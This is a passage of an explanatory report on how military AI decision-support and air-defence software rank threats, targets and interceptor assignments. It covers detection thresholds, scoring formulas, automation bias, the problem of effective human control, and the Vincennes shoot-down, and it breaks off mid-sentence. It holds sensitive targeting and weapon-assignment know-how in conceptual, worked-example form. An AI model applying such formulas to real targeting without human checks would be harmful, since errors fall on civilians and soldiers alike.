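# How military AI systems rank threats, targets and options, and what the ranking does to human judgment

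## How a system decides what its operators see first

A military decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person takes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone stepping in. Decision-support software can point out relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions, including targets to attack, though *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that a given system may do only one of these. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on elaborate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data, which lets them work on photographs, intercepted calls and free text. Both kinds of system affect what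 a person sees first, because they put some items near the top of a list, show some in red, and leave a great many off the screen.

### More pictures than eyes

Armed forces give this work to software because there is so much of it. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, told a conference that reading the next 20 years' pictures by hand would take eight million analysts. NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, the text of his speech, gives that figure, but Federal News Network reported six million for what looks like the same calculation. The projection is old and useful only as an order of magnitude. The same news report gives a firmer figure for one company, Planet Labs, which was taking 1.5 million pictures a day with 150 satellites. At a minute per picture, looking through one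 day's output would take about 3,100 people working eight-hour shifts. In 2025 a later director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was still telling the satellite industry to expect more terabytes from space over the next eight years, according to Via Satellite's *Show Daily 2025 Day 2 Issue* (2025).

Cardillo's speech also described a program called Beachfront, which traced the coastline of a river delta in under six minutes, a task that would have taken an analyst five hours. A traced coastline is easy to check, since anyone can lay the line over the photograph and see whether it fits. It is much harder to check a system's choice of which of ten thousand vehicles an analyst should look at.

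### One truck, four steps

Suppose that a satellite photographs a covered truck beside a barn, and that the truck is in fact a rocket launcher. Between the photograph and a commander's decision, software can shape the outcome at four steps. (The numbers are invented.)

The process starts with detection. A model trained on labelled pictures gives a truck the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score of 0.64, which measures how strongly the model's output favours that label. The score may differ from the chance that the label is right, since a model can score a whole class of objects at 0.64 and mislabel nine in ten of them. The system then compares the score with a threshold, above which it shows an item, flags it or treats it as a target. The truck appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.6, but at 0.7 it stays hidden and the operator has no sign that it was a possible launcher. An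 engineer may have set the threshold years earlier, or the unit may have set it itself. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, a large American defence software company, claims users of its MetaConstellation platform can write their own rules for what triggers a notification.

The system then calculates a priority score for the truck, which might combine the range of its rockets, its distance from friendly troops and the age of the picture. Scoring the danger to whatever the force is defending is called threat evaluation. When the score is used to put an object or person forward for approval as a target, the result is called a target nomination. The weights in the formula reflect the judgment of whoever wrote it. A formula that gives distance heavy weight will rank a mortar two kilometres away above a launcher forty kilometres away, and its writer made that choice without having seen either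 weapon. Blanchard and Bruun point out more generally that these systems can require people to decide questions about targets, such as which types count, as early as design and development.

The system then uses the scores to set the order of items and how they appear on the display. Prioritisation puts items in the order in which people should look at them or act on them. Salience is how strongly an item on a display draws attention, through colour, position, boxes, sound or motion. A ranked list doesn't show how far apart the scores are or how uncertain they are. If the truck scores 70 and the item above it scores 71, the gap may be well within the error of both scores, yet the truck is now ninth and is left off a screen that shows eight rows.

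The system offers options last. The operator scrolls down, opens the entry and finds three courses of action, each with forces, timing and route: artillery in six minutes, an aircraft in twenty, or a drone to keep watch. Wood and colleagues describe software that generates, evaluates and ranks options in this way. The commander can still choose something else, such as sending a patrol to ask who owns the truck, but somebody has to think of it and work out the timings, which the listed options already include.

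A single ranking does not measure everything that makes an item worth attention, though it is easy to read it that way. Urgency is how soon harm follows, or a chance disappears, if nobody acts. Actionability is whether operators can do anything useful about the item with the forces, permissions and knowledge they have. Salience is how much the item stands out, which depends only on the display. A launcher raising its tubes is urgent even if its icon is small and grey, but a unit with no weapon in range may only be able to warn others. A flashing alert about a failed sensor can be the most salient item on the screen even if the repair could wait until morning. A fuel depot is easy to strike and will still be there next week, but a formula that rewards actionability will rank it near the top because its coordinates and a suitable weapon are already on file.

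### What a threshold leaves out

The detection step determines much of what operators see. For example, a region might hold 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector that finds 90% of the targets fails to flag 10 of them, which are called misses. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 198 false alarms.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
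| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are right, even though the detector has a 90% hit rate and a 2% error rate. The other objects outnumber the targets 99 to one, so 2% of them is more than 90% of the targets. In a region with 1,000 real targets among the 10,000 objects, the same detector would raise 1,080 flags and 83% would be right. With only ten real targets, about 4% would be right. A unit that learned to trust its screen in a region with many targets would be badly misled in one with few, even if the detector worked equally well in both. The detector may also work less well in one region than in the other. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in a 2025 brief for commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully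 from their training data.

The false alarms are also easier to correct than the misses. All 198 appear on the screen, where a person can open each one and look again. The ten misses never appear there, and finding them means searching the 9,712 unflagged objects by hand, which is the work the software was meant to avoid.

Suppose the unit tires of false alarms and raises the threshold, so that the detector finds 70% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The list shrinks to about 120 flags, of which 58% are right. The detector now misses 30 targets instead of ten, but an operator who judges it by its flags alone cannot tell and will think it has improved. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed launcher does compared with a wasted check, or with a strike on a farmer's truck that nobody checked.

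The detector is still worth using. An analyst on an eight-hour shift has 100 seconds for each of the 288 flags. Without the detector, the analyst would have less than three seconds for each of the 10,000 objects and at that pace would miss many more than ten.

### Where people look

An item on the screen can still go unseen. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-workers have been developing a model of this since 2001, known as SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA's simulation of pilots at work. The attraction of an area of interest, such as one instrument or one window, is

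P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

where the capital letters describe the display or the surroundings and the small letters say how much weight each property has in steering the operator's attention.

S is salience, which the NASA version assigns to events on a scale from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for something that flashes repeatedly. EF is effort, the only term that is subtracted. A look becomes less likely the further the eyes or head must turn, and anything 90 degrees or more away gets the maximum effort score. EX is expectancy, which the model estimates from how often things change in a place. A pilot watches the horizon line closely in turbulence because it keeps moving, but has little reason to watch the altimeter in a steady descent. V is value, the importance of each task multiplied by the relevance of the place to it, summed across tasks. In an example from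 Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has a weight of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The value of the main flight display is 0.08.

The model has predicted pilots' scanning well. In a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747, Wickens and Sebok found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots actually looked. The model also explains why making an alarm brighter does not guarantee that people will notice it. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that task demands and the rest of the display also affect whether people notice an alert. Expectancy may have a large effect too. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled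 25 simulator studies of pilots facing events such as an aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure in the same experiment. Nearly all of that difference came from events outside the window. For events on the instruments, the miss rate was 41% in both cases.

The figures for pilots will not carry over to targeting staff, but the mechanism probably will. A ranked display affects salience, effort, expectancy and value all at once. A red box makes an item more salient, and the top row takes no effort to reach. Weeks of useful alerts lead operators to expect more of them. The label "priority 1" gives an item a value that nobody at the screen has had to work out. An unmarked area of the map is at a disadvantage on all four.

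### Following the mark and fixing on it

A cue is a mark or signal that points an operator to one place or item, and anything it does not mark is uncued. Cues can lead people to make mistakes in two ways, and experimenters have measured both using displays that mark only some targets.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. In the worked example, an operator shows this bias by approving one of the 198 false alarms without looking, or by assuming an unflagged road is empty. Fluent text can make the bias worse. CSET warns that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

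Attentional tunnelling is focusing on a cued item for so long that other important items go unnoticed. It can happen even when operators don't trust the machine too much. An operator who doubts the machine and spends five minutes checking one flagged truck has avoided automation bias but may still miss other important items. A related effect occurs in aviation. A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of pilots, so they can read it while facing the outside world. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots using one still missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for pilots without one.

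### Authority and the means to use it

Officials usually defend these systems by pointing to the person at the end of the process. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in 2026. Lyngaas (2026), who quoted the statement in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limit on where in the process AI may operate.

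Hegseth described formal control, which is the authority to approve or refuse. Effective control also requires the time, information and alternatives to use that authority. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar distinction before a congressional commission in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, adding that the person deciding often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

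An analyst with 100 seconds per flag may be able to refuse a bad one if they have the original photograph, last week's photograph and a colleague to call. If they have only a cropped image and a score of 0.64, even an hour would not help much, although their formal control is the same. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a false identification by decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. How well this safeguard works depends on the person's means of refusing. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that over-reliance can turn the user into a "passive approver".

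### Does triage free judgment or pre-empt it?

Supporters hold that triage frees people for the work that needs them. A US Central Command spokesman said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data in the 2026 campaign against Iran so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said that the tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). In both statements, Central Command is describing its own conduct. The saving in labour has better support. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, did with 20 people what had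 taken 2,000 in 2003.

Critics answer that much has already been decided by the time the 20 people begin to judge. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that military doctrine governs who may decide but assumes that commanders can see their options, and that this assumption fails once software determines which options reach them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) similarly writes in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

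This seems right as a description, and the four steps support it. As an objection it needs a comparison, because commanders never saw everything. Cardillo recalled in the Federal News Network report that before automation, either a person examined an image or it went into the library unexamined, so a lack of staff also structured the decision space. The threshold changes the pattern of the gaps. An overworked analyst misses things haphazardly, while a detector that scores covered trucks too low will do so every day in every unit that runs it, and an enemy who notices can cover more trucks.

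Some positions fall between the two camps. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, holds that AI redistributes thinking across people, data, models and interfaces, so evaluations should cover the whole arrangement and how well it fits its surroundings. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes using the same technology to routinely challenge the recommendations, testing each one against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

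Much of the disagreement is about how the saved time is used. Supporters assume that analysts will spend it on verification, but headquarters could as easily use it to process more objects. If headquarters responds to the detector's success by feeding it 30,000 objects a shift instead of 10,000, the analyst's time per flag falls from 100 seconds to 33. A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat said in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) that the pressure to find more targets grows the longer any conflict lasts. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affected their users' judgment.

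## Air-defence software that ranks incoming threats

Before air defence had computers, it had a procedure for ordering what commanders looked at. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes how British servicewomen moved icons around a large map as radar reports came in, and how commanders used the map to assign fighters against bombers. Roux and van Vuuren count this among the first decision-support systems for threat evaluation. Software now updates the map and ranks the objects on it by danger. A second program may then propose a weapon for each.

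*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), written for Australia's defence research organisation, describes how officers on a warship handle threats. One officer detects, tracks and classifies contacts, a principal warfare officer ranks the threats and decides on a response, and a fire control officer carries it out. The warfare officers choose whether the ranking is manual, automatic or a mixture. Hammond notes that a person may catch a wrong decision but may also take too long. A cruise missile flying at 280 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 71 seconds, so an officer facing ten of them has about seven seconds for each.

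The inner workings of threat-ranking software in service usually stay secret, according to *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007). Outsiders can learn how such a ranking works from published designs and research prototypes, but not which formula a particular ship or battery uses.

### What goes into a threat score

Most published methods sort their inputs into three groups. Proximity covers where the object is and how soon it could reach what the force is defending. Capability covers the damage it could do, which depends on its type, weapons, fuel and range. Intent covers whether the people controlling it mean to attack. Software has to infer intent from behaviour, such as weaving, jamming, departing from a filed flight plan or switching on the radar that guides weapons. It can also use the reply to an "identify friend or foe" challenge, a coded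 radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

Proximity is the easiest to calculate. The closest point of approach is the point on the object's path where it will come nearest to the defended ship, if neither changes course or speed. If r is the line from the object to the ship and v is the object's velocity relative to the ship, the object gets there after

t = (r · v) / |v|²

Hammond supposes that the target turns 90 degrees at that point and heads for the ship. The time before hit is t plus the time this last leg takes. In Hammond's example, the ship is stationary at (3, 5), and a target at (2, 3) has velocity (5, 3), in arbitrary units of distance per second. So r is (1, 2), r · v is 11 and |v|² is 34, and the target reaches its closest point after 0.32 seconds. It is then 1.20 units from the ship and takes another 0.21 seconds to reach it. The time before hit is therefore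 0.53 seconds (Hammond's table has 0.54).

This is optimistic, because a target that turned towards the ship at once would arrive in 0.38 seconds. Roux and van Vuuren suggest a worst-case alternative, which calculates the arrival time as if the aircraft made its tightest possible turn and then flew at the asset at top speed. That is safer against any single attacker, but it makes almost everything nearby look urgent, including an airliner that will stay on its route. Neither version helps distinguish the airliner from a bomber. Hammond stresses that identification has to be right before the ranking starts, and cites the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

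Once the crew knows what type of aircraft it is facing, capability is fairly easy to judge, but intent is much harder. Roux and van Vuuren say that decision-support software for threat evaluation is hard to develop mainly because evidence of intent may be spread widely over space and time, nobody can list in advance everything that would count as evidence, and there is no good model of how a pilot's intentions produce the pilot's movements. Yet experienced people seem to rely on this kind of evidence. İşcan's *Regional Value Analysis at Threat Evaluation*, a set of slides from the Turkish Air War College, lists 18 cues that the researchers Liebhaber and Feher identified. Six of them are basic: origin, the reply to the identification challenge, intelligence reports, whether the aircraft is on an air route, altitude, and radar and electronic emissions. The other twelve include distance, speed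 and closest point of approach.

### Rules and weighted scores

The simplest way to turn these inputs into a threat level is a set of if-then rules. Hammond gives two examples. If an aircraft doesn't answer the identification challenge and isn't military, its threat level is 2. If an aircraft is off its flight plan and isn't manoeuvring evasively, its threat level is 3. An airliner with a broken transponder that has strayed from its route meets both conditions, so its threat level depends on which rule the programmer put first.

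Rules are quick, and an officer can see why an aircraft got its threat level. But every question needs a yes or no answer, and the sensor data may not support either. A friendly aircraft that happens to fit the rule for a hostile one is labelled hostile, as happened with Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Rules can also flag aircraft without ranking them. In Roux and van Vuuren's design, the lowest of three levels alerts the operator when an aircraft's speed suddenly departs from its own average, or when it enters forbidden airspace or starts jamming. These flags can't show which of two aircraft is the greater threat, but they require very little knowledge of the enemy.

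A weighted score puts the aircraft in order. The designer rates each aircraft from 0 to 1 on proximity, capability and intent, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results. In this invented example, three aircraft are approaching. Aircraft A is close, but poorly armed and behaving normally. B is further away and heavily armed. C is the furthest away and is behaving as if about to attack.

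| Aircraft | Proximity | Capability | Intent | Proximity-heavy weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Intent-heavy weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | Intent-heavy weights, C's intent entered as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

From the same sensor data, proximity-heavy weights produce the order A, B, C, and intent-heavy weights produce C, B, A. Both sets of weights are defensible, since there is good reason to prioritise distance on a ship whose crew expects sea-skimming missiles, and behaviour at a battery beside a busy air route. Small changes in the weights can also alter the order. Moving the proximity-heavy weights a fifth of the way towards the intent-heavy ones, to 0.52, 0.22 and 0.26, puts B narrowly ahead of A.

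The last column of the table shows a more worrying case, in which nobody knows C's intent because it is too far away for anyone to have watched it for long, and the software fills the empty field with a zero. C drops from first place to last. The display shows a score of 0.24, but the true score could be anything from 0.24 to 0.74, which could put C anywhere on the list.

How much this matters depends on the weights. If the software weights proximity heavily, C ranks last whatever its intent, so the crew loses nothing by not finding out what it intends. If the software weights intent heavily, finding out what C is doing may be the most useful thing the crew could do in the next minute, but C's place at the bottom of the list discourages them from doing it.

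Real models have more terms but can work in the same way. Hammond reproduces an air-defence model by Benavoli and co-workers in which threat is the sum of hostile intent and capability. Hostile intent gets one point each for evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures, a state of war and not being a friend, and two points for an active fire control radar. In wartime, therefore, every contact gets an extra point. This does not change their order, but it brings every contact, even one that has done nothing, closer to any fixed threshold for engagement.

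### Unknown is not the same as harmless

A Bayesian network uses probabilities in place of points. Its designer decides which variables depend on which and fills in a table of probabilities for each, and the software updates them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Hammond's small example has three variables. The target is capable of attack with probability 0.9. It is hostile with probability 0.7 if capable and 0.2 if not. It is certainly a threat if it is both, a threat with probability 0.1 if it is only capable and 0.2 if it is only hostile, and no threat if it is neither. Adding up the four cases gives

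P(threat) = 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

or 66.1%. The same tables can be used to work out what further evidence would do. If the crew learned for certain that the target was hostile, the figure would rise to 97.5%, and if they learned that it was not, it would fall to 7.7%. So nearly everything here depends on intent, which is the input that people find hardest to judge.

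Roux and van Vuuren complain that military models often add or subtract quantities measured in different units. Probabilities share a common unit, so they put a probability model at the top level of their design. The model multiplies the chance that an aircraft will attack an asset, the chance that the attack will hit and the chance that a hit will destroy the asset. It repeats this for every combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, and weights each combination by how likely it is. These estimates require detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, which enemies keep secret. Roux and van Vuuren therefore want the simpler models to run alongside the probability model, which would stay in the background until it starts to detect hostile behaviour.

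A Bayesian network also needs a number in every cell, even if nobody knows what it should be. If a designer enters 0.5 for lack of data, the output looks the same as if a thousand past encounters had split evenly. Evidential networks, which use a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, avoid this by letting the designer leave some belief uncommitted. The designer distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities as well as single ones. Mass on the set {friend, not a friend} means only that the answer is one of the two.

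For example, the Benavoli model has a rule that an aircraft which fails to answer the identification challenge is "not a friend" with a confidence of 10 to 30%. The network represents this by assigning 0.1 to "not a friend", 0.7 to "friend" and 0.2 to the set of both. Hammond gives a single probability of 0.20 as the nearest Bayesian equivalent and calls it very approximate. The single figure doesn't show that the true probability might be as low as 0.10 or as high as 0.30.

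Hammond ran the Benavoli model on three extreme cases. When all eight inputs were unknown, the network assigned each of the eleven threat levels from 0 to 1 the same probability, 0.0909. When every input pointed to a low threat (a merchant type in peacetime, answering the challenge, on its flight plan, radar off), it assigned a probability of 0.556 to the lowest level and zero to every level above 0.3. When every input pointed to a high threat, it assigned 0.398 to the highest level and zero to every level below 0.7. The model's output therefore distinguishes an unknown aircraft from one that the crew has good reason to think harmless.

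It only looks different if the display shows the whole distribution, though. To get a usable probability, the network's last step shares the mass on each set equally among its members:

BetP(x) = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain x

In the example of the silent aircraft, half of the uncommitted 0.2 goes to "not a friend", which gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the same as the Bayesian figure. If the software then ranks by average threat level, the three extreme cases score about 0.50, 0.07 and 0.90, and the unknown aircraft, at 0.50, lands in the middle of the list. That is much better than the bottom, but an officer who sees only "0.5" can't tell whether little is known about the aircraft or plenty of evidence shows it to be a moderate threat. Hammond recognised that probabilities might not suit the people using them, suggested ranges as one alternative, and recommended that human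 factors specialists study the question.

Hammond concludes that evidential networks are more likely than Bayesian networks to give realistic rankings. The study supports only the narrower claim that they can represent something Bayesian networks cannot. Hammond did not compare either kind of ranking with the judgment of experienced officers or the outcome of simulated attacks. The study also offers a new model for ships, in which priority is twice the capability score plus scores for the possibility of attack and for firing constraints such as bad weather or friendly ships nearby. Hammond presents it as a prototype and warns against inferring anything from its output until someone has validated the code.

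According to the text, firing constraints should lower a threat's priority, but the printed equation adds them, on a scale whose top value is labelled "highest firing constraints". If the equation were applied as printed, a target next to a friendly ship would move up the list. An officer who saw only the finished ranking could not spot such an error.

### The most dangerous threat may not get the first missile

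Ranking threats by danger still doesn't settle what to shoot at. That is the weapon assignment problem, and its usual form is to minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of threat j, meaning the harm it will do if it gets through, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such weapons assigned to it. The product is the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it, so the sum is the harm the defender should expect.

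Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two missiles are coming in. The ballistic missile has a value of 10, and the interceptor has a 0.3 chance of destroying it. The cruise missile has a value of 6, and the interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. Firing at the ballistic missile reduces the expected harm by 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, while firing at the cruise missile reduces it by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the interceptor should go to the cruise missile. The ballistic missile is more dangerous and may well be more urgent, but the cruise missile is more actionable. An officer who fired at the top threat on a correct threat list would therefore choose the wrong target.

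With more interceptors, the best choice of target changes. Once one interceptor is heading for the cruise missile, a second would reduce the expected harm by only 0.96, because the first will probably stop it. The next four should all go to the ballistic missile, where they reduce the expected harm by 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.0.

When every weapon is the same, software can assign them one at a time, taking the largest gain first. This can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose the battery has a missile and a gun. The missile has a 0.5 chance of stopping the ballistic missile and a 0.9 chance of stopping the cruise missile. The gun's chances are 0.4 and 0.1. If the software gives the most dangerous threat the best available weapon and then moves on to the next, it assigns the missile to the ballistic threat and the gun to the cruise missile, for a total gain of 5.6. Swapping them gives 9.4. Roux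 and van Vuuren call the first approach threat-by-threat assignment and distinguish it from multi-threat assignment, which considers the threats together. They note that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Software under time pressure may therefore have to accept a good assignment that isn't necessarily the best.

The formula also assumes that the defender wants to reduce expected harm. That goal doesn't suit a ship that a single hit would sink, because stopping most of the missiles wouldn't save it. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare three other goals for a defender who fires in rounds and sees the result of each: clearing all the threats as fast as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible before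 the deadline. They prove that, with two threats and either deadline goal, the best first round puts a larger share of the fire on the harder threat the further away the deadline is.

They also find that the crudest policy, spreading fire evenly over the remaining threats, is optimal for all three goals when the threats are equally hard to hit, and sensible when nobody knows which are harder. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves a similar result for a single salvo of identical interceptors against identical threats. With four interceptors, two threats and a kill probability of one half, an even split lets an average of 0.5 threats through, compared with 0.63 if each interceptor picks its threat at random. To be worth having, a ranking ought to do better than an even spread. But both papers value all threats equally, so they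 don't show that a defender can ignore differences in value.

Newer tools still need a threat score. In a simulation in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a large language model assigns ten interceptors to ten targets that are attacking three sites. The prompt supplies the distances, the closing speeds and a threat level for each target, so the difficult judgment of how dangerous each target is has been made before the model starts.

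### A test against "closest threat first"

Many air-defence systems have relied on a much simpler rule, according to *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026). The software takes the closest threat, or the one with the least time to impact, assigns the first available interceptor that can reach it in time, and moves on to the next threat. In July 2026, the three researchers, from the Czech University of Defence, published a simulation that tests an alternative.

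Their method gives every pairing of an interceptor and a threat a weighted score for the chance of a kill, the time available and the cost. It rules out any pairing in which the threat is out of range or would arrive before the interceptor could meet it. Each simulated raid had 20 threats: ten drones, three loitering munitions (which circle before they strike), two cruise missiles, a ballistic missile and four unguided rockets. The defender had 15 interceptors, made up of twelve missiles of three ranges and three guns, each good for one engagement. The researchers ran 150 raids for each of three sets of weights. The "balanced" set gave 0.5 to kill chance, 0.3 to time and 0.2 to cost, with these average results:

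| Per raid | Closest threat first | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors used | 10.67 | 11.13 |
| Expected kills | 5.91 | 6.54 |
| Threats getting through | 14.09 | 13.46 |
| Spare time per engagement | 208 s | 478 s |
| Cost per expected kill | €728,300 | €663,800 |

The new method destroys 10.7% more threats than the old rule, or about two more threats for every three raids, and total spending rises by about 1%. It also beats the old rule under the other two sets of weights, but the measure there is the total weighted score, which only the new method is designed to maximise, so this result is expected.

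Some or all of the extra kills might come from choosing better weapons rather than from ordering the threats better, because the old rule takes the first interceptor that will do, while the new method looks for a good match. Comparing the new method with a version of "closest threat first" that picked the best available weapon for each threat would have separated the two effects.

There is a bigger problem with what the simulation counts as success. A kill is a kill, whether it is a small drone or a ballistic missile. The model does give each type of threat a coefficient for how dangerous it is, such as 0.2 for a small drone and 0.75 for a cruise missile, but in the published equations the coefficient has only one effect, which is to reduce the chance of a kill:

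P = base chance × suitability of the weapon × (1 − α × threat coefficient)

If α is 0.5, for example, the last factor is 0.90 for the drone and 0.63 for the cruise missile. All else being equal, the cruise missile gets the lower score and is less likely to get an interceptor, even though it is the more dangerous threat.

The other results fit this reading. A drone at 32 metres per second leaves the defender far more time than a cruise missile at 280, so spare time would rise if interceptors moved from missiles to drones. In the one raid that Starý and colleagues show in detail, the best-scoring pairings are concentrated on threats 1 to 13. If the numbering follows the order in which they list the threats, those are exactly the drones and loitering munitions. They don't report which types of threat got through, so the reading remains an inference.

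Starý and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the next version should account for the value of what each threat is heading for. The study is decent evidence that matching weapons to threats yields more kills per interceptor and per euro. Because the current version leaves out that value, though, there is little reason to think the defended site would be safer.

### Who sets the weights, and when

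People choose the numbers in these formulas at several times, mostly well before an attack. Designers choose the inputs and their coefficients first, perhaps years ahead. Hammond built the new ship model after some consultation with navy specialists, and describes its numerical threat values as arbitrary and open to adjustment. A more systematic approach is the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare factors two at a time, judging for example whether intent matters more than range and by how much, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) applies it to a simulated raid on an airfield. The resulting ranking places a cargo aircraft that is very close and intends to attack far above a distant Su-27 fighter as a threat. That seems sensible, but it depends on someone having correctly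 entered the cargo aircraft's intent.

In the kind of operation that Roux and van Vuuren describe, planners usually set a priority for each defended asset before deployment, based on its importance to the mission, how easily engineers could repair it and how vulnerable it is. The software multiplies an aircraft's threat to each asset by that asset's priority and adds up the results. Suppose that an air base has a priority of 0.8 and a bridge 0.2. An aircraft that is almost certainly attacking the bridge (0.9 for the bridge, 0.1 for the base) scores 0.26. One that might be attacking the base (0.4 for the base, 0.1 for the bridge) scores 0.34 and ranks higher. If the army starts moving troops across the bridge that night, the ranking will be wrong until someone changes the priorities, which the design allows in real time.

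During an attack, the fire control officer in this design can still switch models on and off, disregard a ranking, and confirm or order each engagement. The Czech method would also let a commander move between weights that favour kills and weights that favour saving money. How effective this formal control is depends on what the officer can see. A list with aircraft A at 0.64 and B at 0.58 doesn't show that a small change in the weights would reverse their order, or that C's score includes a guess. A display could mark both, for instance by showing which aircraft change places under another reasonable set of weights, so that the officer knows where a few seconds of thought might make a difference.

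Commercial pressure may push designers the other way. Roux and van Vuuren write that a product will sell only if its output confirms what operators already think, since many operators are set in their ways and their methods differ. They also hold that developers shouldn't try to replace or outperform the operator. A navy or an army would understandably want that assurance, but a ranking can help correct an officer's mistake only if it sometimes disagrees with the officer and the officer has the time and information to find out why.

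## The USS Vincennes and the displays designed after it

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar, computers that track many objects at once, and screens that display the results. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately as it climbed, but the men advising the captain believed it was an F-14 fighter diving at them.

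Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which preserved the radar track and many of the operators' button presses. The American military was investigating itself, and the team had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran. The tapes did not record what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their own consoles, so nobody can reconstruct what those three officers looked at.

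### Seven minutes

Iranian gunboats had fired on a helicopter from Vincennes that morning, and by 10:13 Iranian time the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, were shelling them. Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading for the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. That label treated missing information as a sign of threat, unlike a formula that scores missing information as zero.

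At 10:20 the sailor responsible for identification saw a reply to the ship's "identify friend or foe" signal in a military code that Iranian F-14s had been using. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft on the large screen. A minute later someone jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. By then one of the ship's guns had jammed, and Vincennes was turning so hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

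The crew broadcast repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Rogers had obtained permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft didn't turn away, but he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He fired at 10:24, when the aircraft was about ten miles away, and the missiles hit it at eight miles.

The altitudes that Aegis recorded are far from the ones that crew members remembered afterwards:

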